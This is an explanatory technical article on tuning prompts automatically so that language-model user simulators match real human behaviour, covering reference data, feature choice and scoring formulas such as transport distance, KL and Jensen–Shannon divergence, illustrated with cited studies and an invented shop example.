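# Tuning prompts automatically so that a language model's behaviour matches human data

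## How a prompt is tuned to match human data

Tuning a prompt to human data changes how a language model behaves without changing the model itself. A program measures chosen statistics of the model's text, compares them with the same statistics in text or choices from real people, and tries new versions of the prompt until the two are close. Researchers use the method mostly to make stand-ins for people. The most common is the user simulator, a language model instructed to play a human user in conversation with an AI assistant.

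Without tuning, simulated people can behave very differently from real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared real and simulated customers in customer-service chats. Real customers wrote an average of 9.2 words per message, while the standard simulator wrote 54.6. After an automatic search for better instructions, the simulator averaged 11.4.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

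A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token, which is a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software around the model then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the message ends. Suppose a support assistant has just asked a simulated customer for an order number. The model might give "It's" a 40% probability of being the first token of the customer's reply and "Which" a 6% probability. If the software draws "Which", the reply will probably be a question.

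A system prompt is the block of instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation, such as "You are a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes." The model bases every prediction on all the preceding text, including the system prompt, so changing the prompt's wording shifts all the later probabilities. The change rarely moves any of them to 0 or 1, so the same prompt can produce a question on one run and a plain answer on the next. The only way to measure this distribution of behaviour is to run the prompt many times and count how often each behaviour occurs.

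A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, but commercial services still return varying answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to server traffic. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds up numbers. That order affects rounding, which can occasionally change which token the software chooses.

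### The loop

The target model is the language model whose behaviour the researcher wants to change. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed. The optimiser model is the language model that writes new instructions. Each version the search tries is a candidate prompt.

1. Collect human data. The texts, conversations or choices that will serve as the standard of comparison make up the human reference. The researcher divides them at the outset into a selection set, for scoring and choosing candidates, and a held-out set, which stays out of the search entirely.
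2. Choose features. A feature is a quantity that a program can compute from text or choices, such as words per message or the share of turns that ask a question. The list of all feature values for one conversation is its feature vector. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses 19 features, among them the rate of polite phrases and the rate at which customers ask the agent to explain something.
3. Generate text with each candidate prompt. The target model runs many times per candidate. For a user simulator, each run is a whole conversation with an assistant.
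4. Score the match. The program computes the same features on the generated text and boils the comparison down to a single number, the score. It can be as crude as the gap between two averages, or it can come from a formula that compares whole distributions.
5. Propose new candidates. The optimiser model receives the earlier prompts and their scores, often with excerpts from the best and worst conversations, and writes revisions. Search algorithms differ in which earlier prompts they build on.
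6. Select. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, and the researcher keeps the candidate with the best score on the selection set.
7. Test on held-out data. The winner's score often drops here, because the search favoured whatever happened to suit the selection set. The size of the drop is the inflation.

The scale of tuning varies considerably. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, tuned simulated film viewers in three rounds of 100 users each. Their optimiser model could edit only the guidelines and the persona description, and had to keep the prompt under 2,048 tokens. The human data they aimed to match came from ten Amazon customers, which is weak evidence for a claim about how people behave.

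The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* was much larger. For the retail domain, it had 222 human conversations to work with and another 120 for the final test. Scoring each candidate took 25 to 50 simulated conversations, so the full 70 rounds would take 1,750 to 3,500. The optimiser model rewrites a short program, which generates different extra instructions for each simulated customer and adds them to the end of the normal system prompt. The instructions vary because the score rewards coverage, meaning how much of the range of human behaviour the simulated customers span, as well as how closely each one resembles a human.

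### An invented example

In this made-up example, a shop wants to test its support assistant on simulated customers. In the shop's chat logs, real customers ask a clarifying question, such as "do you mean the order number or the tracking number?", in 12% of their turns. The shop uses this share as its only feature. It scores each prompt as 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and human shares. The first round has three candidate prompts.

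| Candidate prompt | Turns with a clarifying question | Gap from 12% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You are a customer. Make sure you understand everything the agent tells you." | 31% | 19 | 81 |
| B: "You are a customer. Ask only if you cannot go on without the answer." | 14% | 2 | 98 |
| C: "You are a customer in a hurry. Keep it short." | 5% | 7 | 93 |

After prompt B wins the round, the optimiser model receives the table and a few transcripts and writes a revision of B, perhaps "Ask only if you cannot go on without the answer, and never ask the same thing twice." The revision is measured in the same way in the next round, and it replaces B if its result is closer to 12%.

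If each percentage comes from 200 turns, B's 14% is 28 questions, and a second run of the same prompt could easily give 11% or 17% through sampling variation alone. The shop can be confident that B beats A, but it would have much less reason to trust a revision that appears to improve on B by one point.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulated customers on the same retail tasks, using the same AI agent. The simulated customers asked a question in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. The researchers then added one instruction to the prompt by hand, telling the simulated customers to use words like "please" and "thank you" at most once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty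 level. Some of that movement is probably noise, since each task's original level was based on only five runs. The edit also brought the simulated results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Nigerian participants.

### What the method is for

Most of the activity is in user simulators, because developers want to test assistants on long conversations and people are slow and expensive. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a typical case, tests whether coding models ask for missing requirements before writing software. A simulated user has the complete requirements document and answers the coding model's questions, which makes the test cheap to run and easy to repeat. The simulated users follow personas, such as the "Vague Requester" and the "Mind Changer", taken from a dataset of real developers' sessions. Nobody tuned these personas by search, but they reflect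 the same concern that a simulator which only gives correct answers does not behave like a user.

Simulated users can behave differently from real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, who volunteered information early and tolerated the agents' mistakes. The researchers call this an "easy mode". *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between 24 simulators and the range of real user behaviour on coding and writing tasks.

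Social scientists want artificial subjects for surveys and experiments. In the dictator game, for example, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People differ widely in how much they give away, and no single prompt is likely to reproduce that spread. *General Social Agents* (2025) therefore uses a prompt mixture, a set of prompts that are each used for a share of the simulated people. For the dictator game, the prompts might describe one person as selfish, another as altruistic and a third as self-interested but fair. The wording can stay the same while the search adjusts the shares until the simulated choices match the human ones.

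A third use is to get plainer prose that reads less like a model wrote it. Someone can tune the prompt to match a collection of human writing on features such as sentence length or the frequency of stock phrases.

### Why not retrain the model instead

An alternative to tuning the prompt is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on human examples so that its weights change. Many researchers can't do this, because companies run many of the strongest models on their own servers and let outsiders send text and receive text back. OpenAI used to let customers fine-tune some of its models, but it stopped accepting organisations new to the service in May 2026, and the remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Developers are also losing control over sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and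 4.8 return an error if a developer changes the temperature. With a model like that, the prompt is most of what an outsider can adjust.

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and train it, so limited access to weights alone is not a decisive reason to tune prompts instead. For these models, the data and computing power that fine-tuning needs are a stronger reason. Nair and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes large labelled datasets and a lot of computing power, and that data about real users is hard to get where privacy rules are strict. They ran their own prompt search on local machines using an open model, Llama 3.3, and did not change its weights.

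A tuned prompt is also easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, because a person can read and criticise a page of text but not billions of slightly changed numbers. The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* produced instructions such as "use lowercase and shorthand" and "answer only one requested field at a time". Anyone who has worked in customer service can judge whether customers really do that, and can delete a line that looks like a caricature.

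### Where the method comes from

Matching statistics is older than prompting. In the late 2010s, researchers tried to train text generators using two networks, one that produced sentences and another that learned to tell them from real ones. The second network often became so accurate within a few rounds that the first could no longer learn from its feedback. One remedy was feature matching, which trains the generator so that the features of its sentences have the same statistics as those of real sentences. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance*, did this by measuring the smallest total distance that the feature vectors of generated sentences would have to move to match those of real ones. Padhi, Dognin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching*, dropped the second network and matched the mean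 and variance of each feature.

The generator beat the adversarial ones on most measures of quality, but its sentences were too similar. On a measure of overlap between sentences in a collection, real news text scored 0.289 and the generated text scored 0.888. Training had moved the averages and variances towards the human values, but the generated text still lacked much of the variety of human writing.

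The other ancestor is automatic prompt search. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey dozens of such methods in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*. They describe a common procedure that starts with some candidate prompts, evaluates them, makes new ones from the better ones, and stops when progress stops. These steps are the middle of the loop above. Most of these methods optimise performance on a task, such as the share of maths problems a model gets right.

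Measuring human likeness instead of accuracy changes what a score means. A maths problem has a right answer, so a program can mark each output separately, and the ideal prompt gives the right answer every time, with no variation. With a human reference, no single output is right or wrong. A customer who asks a clarifying question is behaving normally, and so is one who doesn't, so the search can only aim to match the 12% rate across many turns. Exceeding the human level is also a mismatch. Nair and colleagues penalise their simulated viewers for too much diversity as well as too little, because an optimiser model rewarded for diversity alone would produce viewers who behave at random.

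The score is also only an indirect measure of what the prompt is meant to achieve. A school that wants correct sums can count them, but the invented shop wants simulated customers who get confused where real customers do, so that testing reveals the failures the assistant would have in use. A prompt could reach exactly 12% with customers who each ask a question about one turn in eight, or with 12 customers in every hundred who ask a question every turn and 88 who never ask one. Both prompts would score 100, so a perfect score doesn't show that the simulated customers get confused in the same places as real ones.

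## Choosing the human data and the features to measure

The invented shop used its own chat logs as the human reference and clarifying questions as its only feature. These choices defined "human" for the whole search, because the optimiser model can only move the target model towards the people in the sample, and only in the behaviours that the features measure.

### Who the people were

A human reference should come from people like the ones the simulator will stand in for, doing the same sort of task with a similar assistant. Public data seldom meets all these conditions. Many studies use WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT, gathered through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* suggests that this skews the sample towards programmers, and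 it uses only the English conversations. A simulator that matched WildChat perfectly could still poorly predict how a pensioner would talk to a bank's assistant.

Behaviour also varies with the task. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that real users express sadness more often when they ask for a song or a poem than when they ask for brand name ideas. Pooling the two tasks in the reference data gives a rate of sadness that is wrong for both. Users also react to the assistant they are talking to. WildChat users talked to ChatGPT, so if the simulated users talk to a newer model, part of any measured gap between real and simulated users may come from the change of assistant.

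Human data can leave out people who quit the conversation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges them. Its reference data includes only people who replied, although real users leave more often after a challenge than simulated users do. Tuning a simulator to that data would not teach it to leave.

One way to avoid these problems is to have people do exactly what the simulator does. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, human participants took the simulator's place on 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent and the same scoring. This makes the comparison much cleaner, but the participants were dealing with imaginary orders and flights, which may have made them more patient than customers with their own money at stake.

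### Giving the simulator the same goal

Researchers pair each simulated conversation with a real one that has the same goal. Otherwise, if the real users wanted help with Python and the simulated ones wanted poems, a comparison would mostly measure the difference in topic. A language model reads each real conversation and writes down what the user was trying to do. The simulator receives that goal and starts a new conversation with an assistant. Liu and colleagues keep each goal under 20 words and leave out personal details, as in "create a resume for an accounts assistant position".

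The amount of detail in the goal affects both how human a simulated user seems and how closely it resembles a particular person. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave simulators a full description of the user's intent and persona, a topic of three to eight words, or no goal. A judge model saw real and simulated users side by side and picked the one who sounded more human. On one dataset, users simulated by Claude Sonnet 4 won 62% of comparisons with the full description, 84% with the topic alone and none with no goal. But when the judge rated how closely each simulated user resembled the particular person, the topic alone scored slightly lower than the full description (.189 against .213), and on a second dataset clearly lower (.378 against .446). A simulated user given a short goal can be fluent and plausible but want something slightly different from the real user.

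A goal also leaves out how the person behaves, and simulators tend to behave like a generic user instead. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) splits the description of each user into a task part and a behaviour part, then revises it by comparing the simulated conversation with the original. One revision raised average fidelity from 3.41 to 4.93 on a ten-point scale, and ten revisions raised it to 6.10. But the description contains information about the conversation it is compared with, so a good match shows that the simulator can imitate someone it has a description of, which is easier than behaving like a new customer.

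### How many people

The shop's 12% also has sampling error. If it was measured on 200 turns, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 7.5% to 16.5%, and halving that uncertainty requires four times as much data. Turns by the same customer also resemble each other, so 200 turns from ten customers give a less precise estimate than 200 turns from 200 customers. A search that brings the simulator to within half a point of 12% is therefore fitting noise in the human data.

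A bigger sample does not correct skew. Hathidara and colleagues grouped conversations by properties such as length and topic and took a minimum number from each group, which keeps the rarer kinds in the reference data. This method cannot add kinds of people or conversation that are missing from the original data.

### Six kinds of feature

The easiest features to measure are counts of words and patterns, such as words per message or the number of question marks. A program gets the same count every time, but the count ignores meaning. For example, counting question marks misses the question "where is my order" and includes the demand "can you just refund me?"

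Scores based on counts can also improve when a simulator gets worse. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulator in ten ways to see which evaluation methods would give it a lower score. Four earlier sets of measures caught at most six of the ten defects. One defect was ending sessions early, before the user could check the work. The undamaged simulator talked for more turns than real people do, so ending sessions early brought their length and mix of turns closer to the human figures, and the researchers' own scores for those features went up.

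Many simple counts together, though, carry a lot of information. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained classifiers to tell real telecom support chats from simulated ones. On conversations from their most realistic simulator, a classifier that used only the frequencies of one- to three-word phrases was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a neural network that processed the whole conversation.

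A lexicon score uses a list of words with assigned values, perhaps +2 for "great" and −3 for "useless", and averages the values of those that appear in a text. It gives a rough idea of how positive or angry a batch of messages is, but it fails on negation and sarcasm, so "great, another error" counts as praise. If real customers are more sarcastic than simulated ones, these mistakes will not cancel out when the two groups are compared.

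Dialogue acts record what a turn does in the conversation, such as asking for information or rejecting a suggestion. Zhou and colleagues compare how often real and simulated users report a bug, add a subtask or tell the agent to proceed. A language model usually assigns the labels, and it makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked their labeller on 90 conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 88% of the users' intents on average, and 77% of the intents it assigned were correct. It assigned explicit negative feedback only 15 times, too few to measure its accuracy on that label well. This matters because complaints are among the things testers most want a simulator to get right.

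*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses the same labeller for real and simulated text so that its errors cancel in the comparison, and repeats the analysis with a model from another family. The errors cancel only if the labeller makes them equally often in both kinds of text, but another model's tidy sentences may well be easier to label than a person's fragments. The paper also cites a calculation in which correlated errors biased the final estimates by about 30% even though 90% of the labels were right.

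A sentence embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can use embeddings without choosing categories in advance. But the individual numbers aren't labelled, so a researcher who finds a gap between the human and model texts has little idea what to change in the prompt. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic more than manner. "Where is my parcel?" and "parcel not here. sort it out" would probably have similar embeddings, although they suggest different kinds of customer.

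To remove the topic from the embedding, a researcher can first have a language model describe the user's behaviour, for instance "gives terse commands and ignores questions", and then embed the description. The comparison won't include anything the description leaves out.

The last kind of feature is a language model's direct rating of how human or coherent a text seems. These ratings can be higher for less realistic text. When Veyret and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge, it gave customers simulated by GPT-4o mini an average of 4.98 for coherence, against 4.52 for real customers. Yet human raters found the GPT-4o mini conversations the least realistic, and the classifiers identified them every time. The judge was rating coherence rather than realism, and models tend to favour their own output, so asking a different model a different question might have worked better. Still, a search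 that maximised this score would have made the simulated customers less like real ones.

Judges look better in some other tests. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), the judge's counts of such behaviour correlated with those of five human annotators at about .55 and .59, roughly as well as the annotators' counts correlated with each other. The judge in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gave real messages an average of 4.07 and model-written versions of them 2.94. But when the researchers adjusted the simulator, human ratings of one aspect of its style rose from 2.18 to 3.32, while the judge's rose only from 1.02 to 1.50.

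### Calibrating a judge

Hathidara and colleagues added two controls to help interpret a judge's scores. Their benchmark has 795 real conversations from four public datasets. In the human–human control, the judge compares a real conversation with itself, and in the model–model control, it compares a simulated conversation with itself. A sound judge should rate the two copies as almost perfectly similar. When it has to pick the more human copy, it should pick each equally often, which gives a win rate of .5, and any departure from these values indicates a bias.

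For the side-by-side test, the researchers also use the controls to rescale the simulator's win rate:

calibrated score = (raw score − model–model score) / (human–human score − model–model score)

They then cut the result off at 0 and 1. Both controls should come out at .5, so the better the judge works, the closer the denominator gets to zero, and a tiny difference in the raw score can push the calibrated score to 0 or 1. Reading the raw win rate alongside the two controls is safer, and the main results chart presents them that way.

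Even with these controls, judges can disagree widely. For the same simulator, GPT-4o, the average similarity to real users ranged from about .45 to .81 depending on the judge, and GPT-4o gave the highest scores when it was the judge. The researchers recommend using several judges. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed moderately well with human raters, with correlations of .61 to .70 for similarity and .53 to .67 for the side-by-side test.

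On two of the datasets, the judge picked the best simulators as more human than the real people more than half the time. On one of those datasets, a plain word count showed that the same simulators used a less varied vocabulary than the real users, a difference that the judge's choices did not reflect.

### Eight dimensions of realism

Liu and colleagues combine several kinds of feature in one framework and keep the results separate.

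| Level | Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Intent | Whether each turn seeks facts, advice, new text and so on |
| | Feedback | Praise, complaints, requests to try again |
| The user's state | Emotion | The emotion a classifier assigns to each sentence |
| | Identity | Mentions of age, job, health, family, past events, plans or beliefs |
| | Knowledge | Statements about what the user seems to know and not know |
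| The text itself | Length | Turns and words per conversation |
| | Linguistics | Readability and range of vocabulary |
| | Error | Mistakes found by a grammar checker |

They compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from cybersecurity to travel planning. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators built by prompting a general-purpose model wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and revealed more about their supposed lives, and most made fewer grammatical errors. Their requests also differed. In conversations about job applications, real people mostly told the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o mini asked for advice on how to do it. Together, these differences create the same "easy mode" that simulated customers created for customer-service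 agents.

Scoring each dimension separately shows trade-offs that a single score would hide. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a persona suited to the task instead of the generic "a human user", the emotions it expressed came closer to the real distribution, and the distance fell from 5.2 to 2.1. But it also talked about itself far too much, and the distance on identity rose from 58.0 to 91.5.

The seventh simulator, UserLM, came closest to real users on most dimensions, but it had an advantage because it had trained on WildChat, which supplied part of the human reference. It wrote only 90 words per conversation, partly because the set-up rejected any message longer than 25 words. The number of turns is also partly artificial, because no simulator could stop before the fourth turn or continue past the tenth.

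### Twenty-four simulators and 500 groups

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* relies on written descriptions of behaviour. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave the users' goals to 24 simulators, of which 22 were general-purpose models and two were trained to simulate users. They prompted the simulators to act like humans, who make typos and don't give all the information at once.

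A language model then described each user's behaviour under six headings, or facets. Four cover the conversation as a whole: how the user makes requests, how they respond to the assistant, what background they give, and their communication style. For the other two, the model labelled each message using established schemes of dialogue acts. The researchers instructed the model to leave out anything specific to the topic. They then embedded the descriptions and clustered them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

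If 2% of real users but only 0.1% of simulated ones fall into a group, the simulator produces that behaviour too rarely. The study measures the overall difference across all 500 groups with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and about 0.69 when real and simulated users never fall into the same group.

Two samples of real users differed by .028 on coding and .020 on writing. The best general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by .246 and .466, and GPT-5.4 was close behind. The worst, a small Qwen model, differed by .608 and .660. UserLM did best of all on writing, at .411, though it had the same advantage as before. Larger models weren't always more realistic: the smaller of two Llama models came closer to real users on both tasks. In one small comparison on writing, a model scored .557 before it was trained as an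 assistant and .609 after. Learning to be helpful may make a model worse at playing a user, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

The gap was much larger for manner than for content. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was .126 away from real users in how it made requests and .550 away in communication style. It was too friendly and grateful, and it rarely reproduced terse, commanding users. The descriptions typical of the groups it missed also contain many phrases such as "did respond" and "lack correction". Many of these groups probably consist of people who sent one message and never came back, which is easy to overlook when writing a prompt for a chatty customer.

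Many simulators also behaved alike, with a divergence below .10 in 30% of comparisons between them. Combining two simulators helped only when they differed in the right way. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 slightly lowered the divergence from the human data, to .226 on coding and .459 on writing.

To check the groups, the researchers showed 15 graduate students three descriptions at a time, two from one group and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups make sense, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate, because the students never saw the conversations. The model that wrote the descriptions, Qwen3.5-122B, also played the assistant and was one of the 24 simulators.

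### How features decide the verdict

The researchers repeated the comparison, embedding the raw conversations instead of the descriptions. On coding, every simulator now looked close to human, with divergences from .039 to .170. The divergences on writing also shrank, but they still ranged from .278 to .429. The order of the simulators also changed.

| Simulator | Coding: descriptions | Coding: raw text | Writing: descriptions | Writing: raw text |
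|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .059 | .466 | .319 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .054 | .479 | .282 |
| UserLM-8b | .349 | .170 | .411 | .361 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .427 | .042 | .613 | .345 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .469 | .043 | .615 | .335 |

Ranking the coding simulators by raw text puts Llama 3.3 70B above Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM last. Ranking them by the descriptions reverses this order. This is probably because each simulator received the real users' goals, so its conversations covered the same topics as theirs, and an embedding of raw text mostly captures topic.

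The descriptions are the better guide for testing assistants, because a tester cares whether the user is terse or vague and already knows that the topic matches. But the study gives no human-to-human figure for raw text, so it is hard to say how close .039 is. Still, the same conversations can pass or fail depending on the features measured, so the result of a prompt search will also depend on the features it uses.

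### Comparing people with people

Two groups of people don't match perfectly, so the target for a simulator's divergence should be the divergence between two human samples, not zero. The researchers got the human figures of .028 and .020 by matching every conversation with one by a different WildChat user who had a similar goal. A simulator that reached .03 on coding would be about as close to the reference as another sample of people.

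Much of the observed gap between people is due to chance. For two random samples from the same population, the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by four times the number of conversations in each sample. With 500 groups and 5,000 conversations per sample, that gives 499/20,000, or about .025, which is almost all of the observed gap. With only 500 conversations per sample, it would be about .25, as large as the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and real users on coding. The comparison between people therefore has to use the same sample size and groups as the comparison with the simulator, and a small study needs far fewer groups.

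Comparing the two samples of real users also shows when a feature is unreliable. On one of the two dialogue-act schemes, they differed by .321 on coding and .331 on writing, but by less than .04 on every other facet. The cause is probably the labels or the way the program clustered them. UserLM's .505 on coding looks much less bad given that the two human samples differ by .321.

The same reasoning applies to scores where higher is better. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a simulator scored 93.2 for how human its reactions were. Real users scored 93.5 on the same measure, so the simulator had almost no room left to improve, even though its score was below 100. The controls in *MIRRORBENCH* can't provide this kind of human baseline, since they compare a conversation with itself and never one person with another.

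The shop can set its own baseline for a close match by splitting its customers at random into two halves and comparing them. If one half asks clarifying questions in 11% of turns and the other in 13%, a simulated customer base at 13% matches the real one as closely as the shop can measure with this data.

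## Scoring the match and what a good score implies

After collecting the human data and choosing the features, the researcher needs a formula that turns the human and model feature values into one score. Two reasonable formulas can give the best score to different prompts from the same set of candidates. The formula also determines what a good score guarantees, which is often less than it seems.

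### Averages and whole distributions

The simplest score is the difference of means:

difference of means = |simulated average − human average|

Some published measures of human likeness compare only average feature values. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses such measures to report how well its simulated customers match people in four areas, including communication style and reactions to errors.

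Suppose half of the shop's customers write 5-word messages and half write 35-word messages, so the average is 20. The shop tries two new candidates. Prompt A makes every simulated customer write 20 words. Prompt B produces 8-word and 38-word messages equally often, for an average of 23. The difference of means is 0 for A and 3 for B, so a search using this score would keep A. But no real customer writes 20-word messages, and B's simulated customers are much more like the shop's two real groups.

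The transport distance, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, compares the whole distributions. It is the smallest average distance that the simulated values would have to move to become the human ones. For a single feature, a program can compute it from the cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of messages with at most x words, then

transport distance = Σ |F_human(x) − F_simulated(x)|, summed over all whole numbers x

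For prompt A, the two shares differ by one half at all 30 lengths from 5 to 34, so the distance is 15 words. For prompt B, they differ by one half at only six lengths (5 to 7 and 35 to 37), so the distance is 3 words and B is the better match by this score.

The same reversal happens with real data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a 2010 survey in which 52 Koreans said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. A predictor that always gives the human average for the promotion has a mean error of 0 but a transport distance of 2.665 packs. One that ignores the promotion and reproduces the pooled human answers has a distance of only 0.641, and none of the ten language models beat it. The model with the lowest mean error, Qwen3-VL-8B at 0.726, had a distance of 1.810. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost twice the mean error but the shortest distance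 of the ten, 1.467. The promotions changed people's answers only modestly, so the pooled answers are unusually hard to beat.

Matching the variance as well as the mean, as Padhi and colleagues did for each feature, helps, but two different distributions can still share both. Suppose prompt C gives 15-word messages 90% of the time and 65-word messages the other 10%. Its average is 20 and its standard deviation is 15, the same as for the real customers, but its transport distance is 16, slightly worse than prompt A's.

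### Comparing shares

Many features sort behaviour into categories, such as asking a question or making a complaint. Let P(c) be the share of human turns in category c and Q(c) the share of simulated turns. Total variation is half the sum of the gaps:

total variation = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. It equals the largest gap between the human and simulated probabilities of any event that depends only on the categories. One minus the total variation is the overlap between the two distributions. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the tuned simulated customers' overlap with real customers averaged 79% across the features, compared with 56% for the standard simulator.

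KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts another. It has two versions, because predicting people from the simulator is different from predicting the simulator from people:

forward KL = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c))

backward KL = Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c) / P(c))

Forward KL is high when the simulator misses things that people do, and backward KL is high when it does things that people rarely do. Suppose real customers give a plain answer in 70% of turns, ask a question in 20% and complain in 10%, while the figures for simulated customers are 80%, 19% and 1%. The total variation is 0.10. The forward KL is 0.147 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the backward KL is 0.074 nats. The forward KL is larger mainly because the simulated customers complain too rarely. If the real and simulated percentages were swapped, the two KL values would swap too.

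The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats both kinds of fault alike. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M)

Here "KL(P from M)" is the sum of P(c) ln(P(c) / M(c)) over all categories c. In the example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.023. Forward KL, unlike Jensen–Shannon, has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the simulator never does something that people do. To avoid this, researchers smooth the data by adding a constant to every category before computing KL. The result then depends partly on the constant, so KL values from different studies are rarely comparable.

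The direction of the KL divergence can determine whether a change counts as an improvement. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* tested a half-and-half mix of UserLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing tasks. Compared with UserLM alone, the mix had lower backward KL (.415 against .424) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (.401 against .411), but higher forward KL (.405 against .392). Someone testing an assistant should probably care more about forward KL, because a simulator that never complains can't be used to test how the assistant handles complaints.

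Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon don't depend on how far apart the categories are. If every message length is its own category, prompts A and B both have a total variation of 1, because neither produces a message of exactly 5 or 35 words. With only two categories, under 20 words and 20 or more, B scores a perfect 0 and A scores 0.5.

### Classifiers and nearest neighbours

Categories are impractical when there are many features. Splitting each of 19 features into just "high" and "low" gives 524,288 combinations, far more than the number of conversations in any study. Some scores therefore use the feature vectors directly.

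One option is to train a classifier on real and simulated conversations and use its estimate of the probability that a conversation is human. The score is the average over the n simulated conversations:

classifier score = (1/n) Σ p(human | feature vector of conversation i)

Averaging the classifier's scores can favour a simulator that lacks the variety of real customers. Suppose the classifier gives terse, irritable customers a 0.95 probability of being human and chatty, polite ones 0.75, and real customers are split evenly between the two types. A simulator that copies this mix perfectly scores 0.85, while one whose customers are all terse and irritable scores 0.95. The average is always highest when every conversation is of the type the classifier rates highest, so a search that uses only this average pushes the simulator towards one stereotype of a human.

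*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a tuned simulator that scored almost the same as real users on a classifier but still behaved noticeably differently. On WildChat conversations, the simulator's classifier score averaged .990 and real users' averaged .989. But on the comparison of average features, the simulator scored 49.7% and real users scored 81.4%. The classifier had been trained to separate real users from the standard simulator, not to detect other differences from human behaviour. If the researchers had retrained it on equal numbers of real conversations and conversations from the tuned simulator, a perfect match would have given a probability of 0.5 for every conversation.

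To counter the pull towards one style, they added a coverage score based on the Chamfer distance, which uses nearest neighbours in both directions:

error = average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one + average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one

coverage = 1 − error / (2 × average distance between two real conversations), with a minimum of 0

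The first average is large when the simulator leaves out some kinds of people, and the second is large when it produces kinds that don't exist. For the shop's message lengths, the average distance between two real messages is 15 words. Every message from prompt A is 15 words from the nearest real message, and every real message is 15 words from the nearest one from prompt A, so the error is 30 and the coverage is 0. For prompt B, the error is 6 and the coverage is 0.8.

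Coverage also misses some mismatches. For example, a fourth prompt, D, gives 5-word messages 95% of the time and 35-word messages the other 5%.

| Prompt | Words per message | Difference of means | Transport distance | Total variation (exact lengths) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 20 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 or 38, equally often | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 15 (90%) or 65 (10%) | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0.1 |
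| D | 5 (95%) or 35 (5%) | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0.45 | 1 |

D has perfect coverage because every real message has an identical simulated one. The number of real messages that share a neighbour doesn't affect the score, so coverage measures the range of behaviour but ignores how common each kind is. The classifier score doesn't measure frequencies directly either, so the 79% overlap in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is useful separate evidence.

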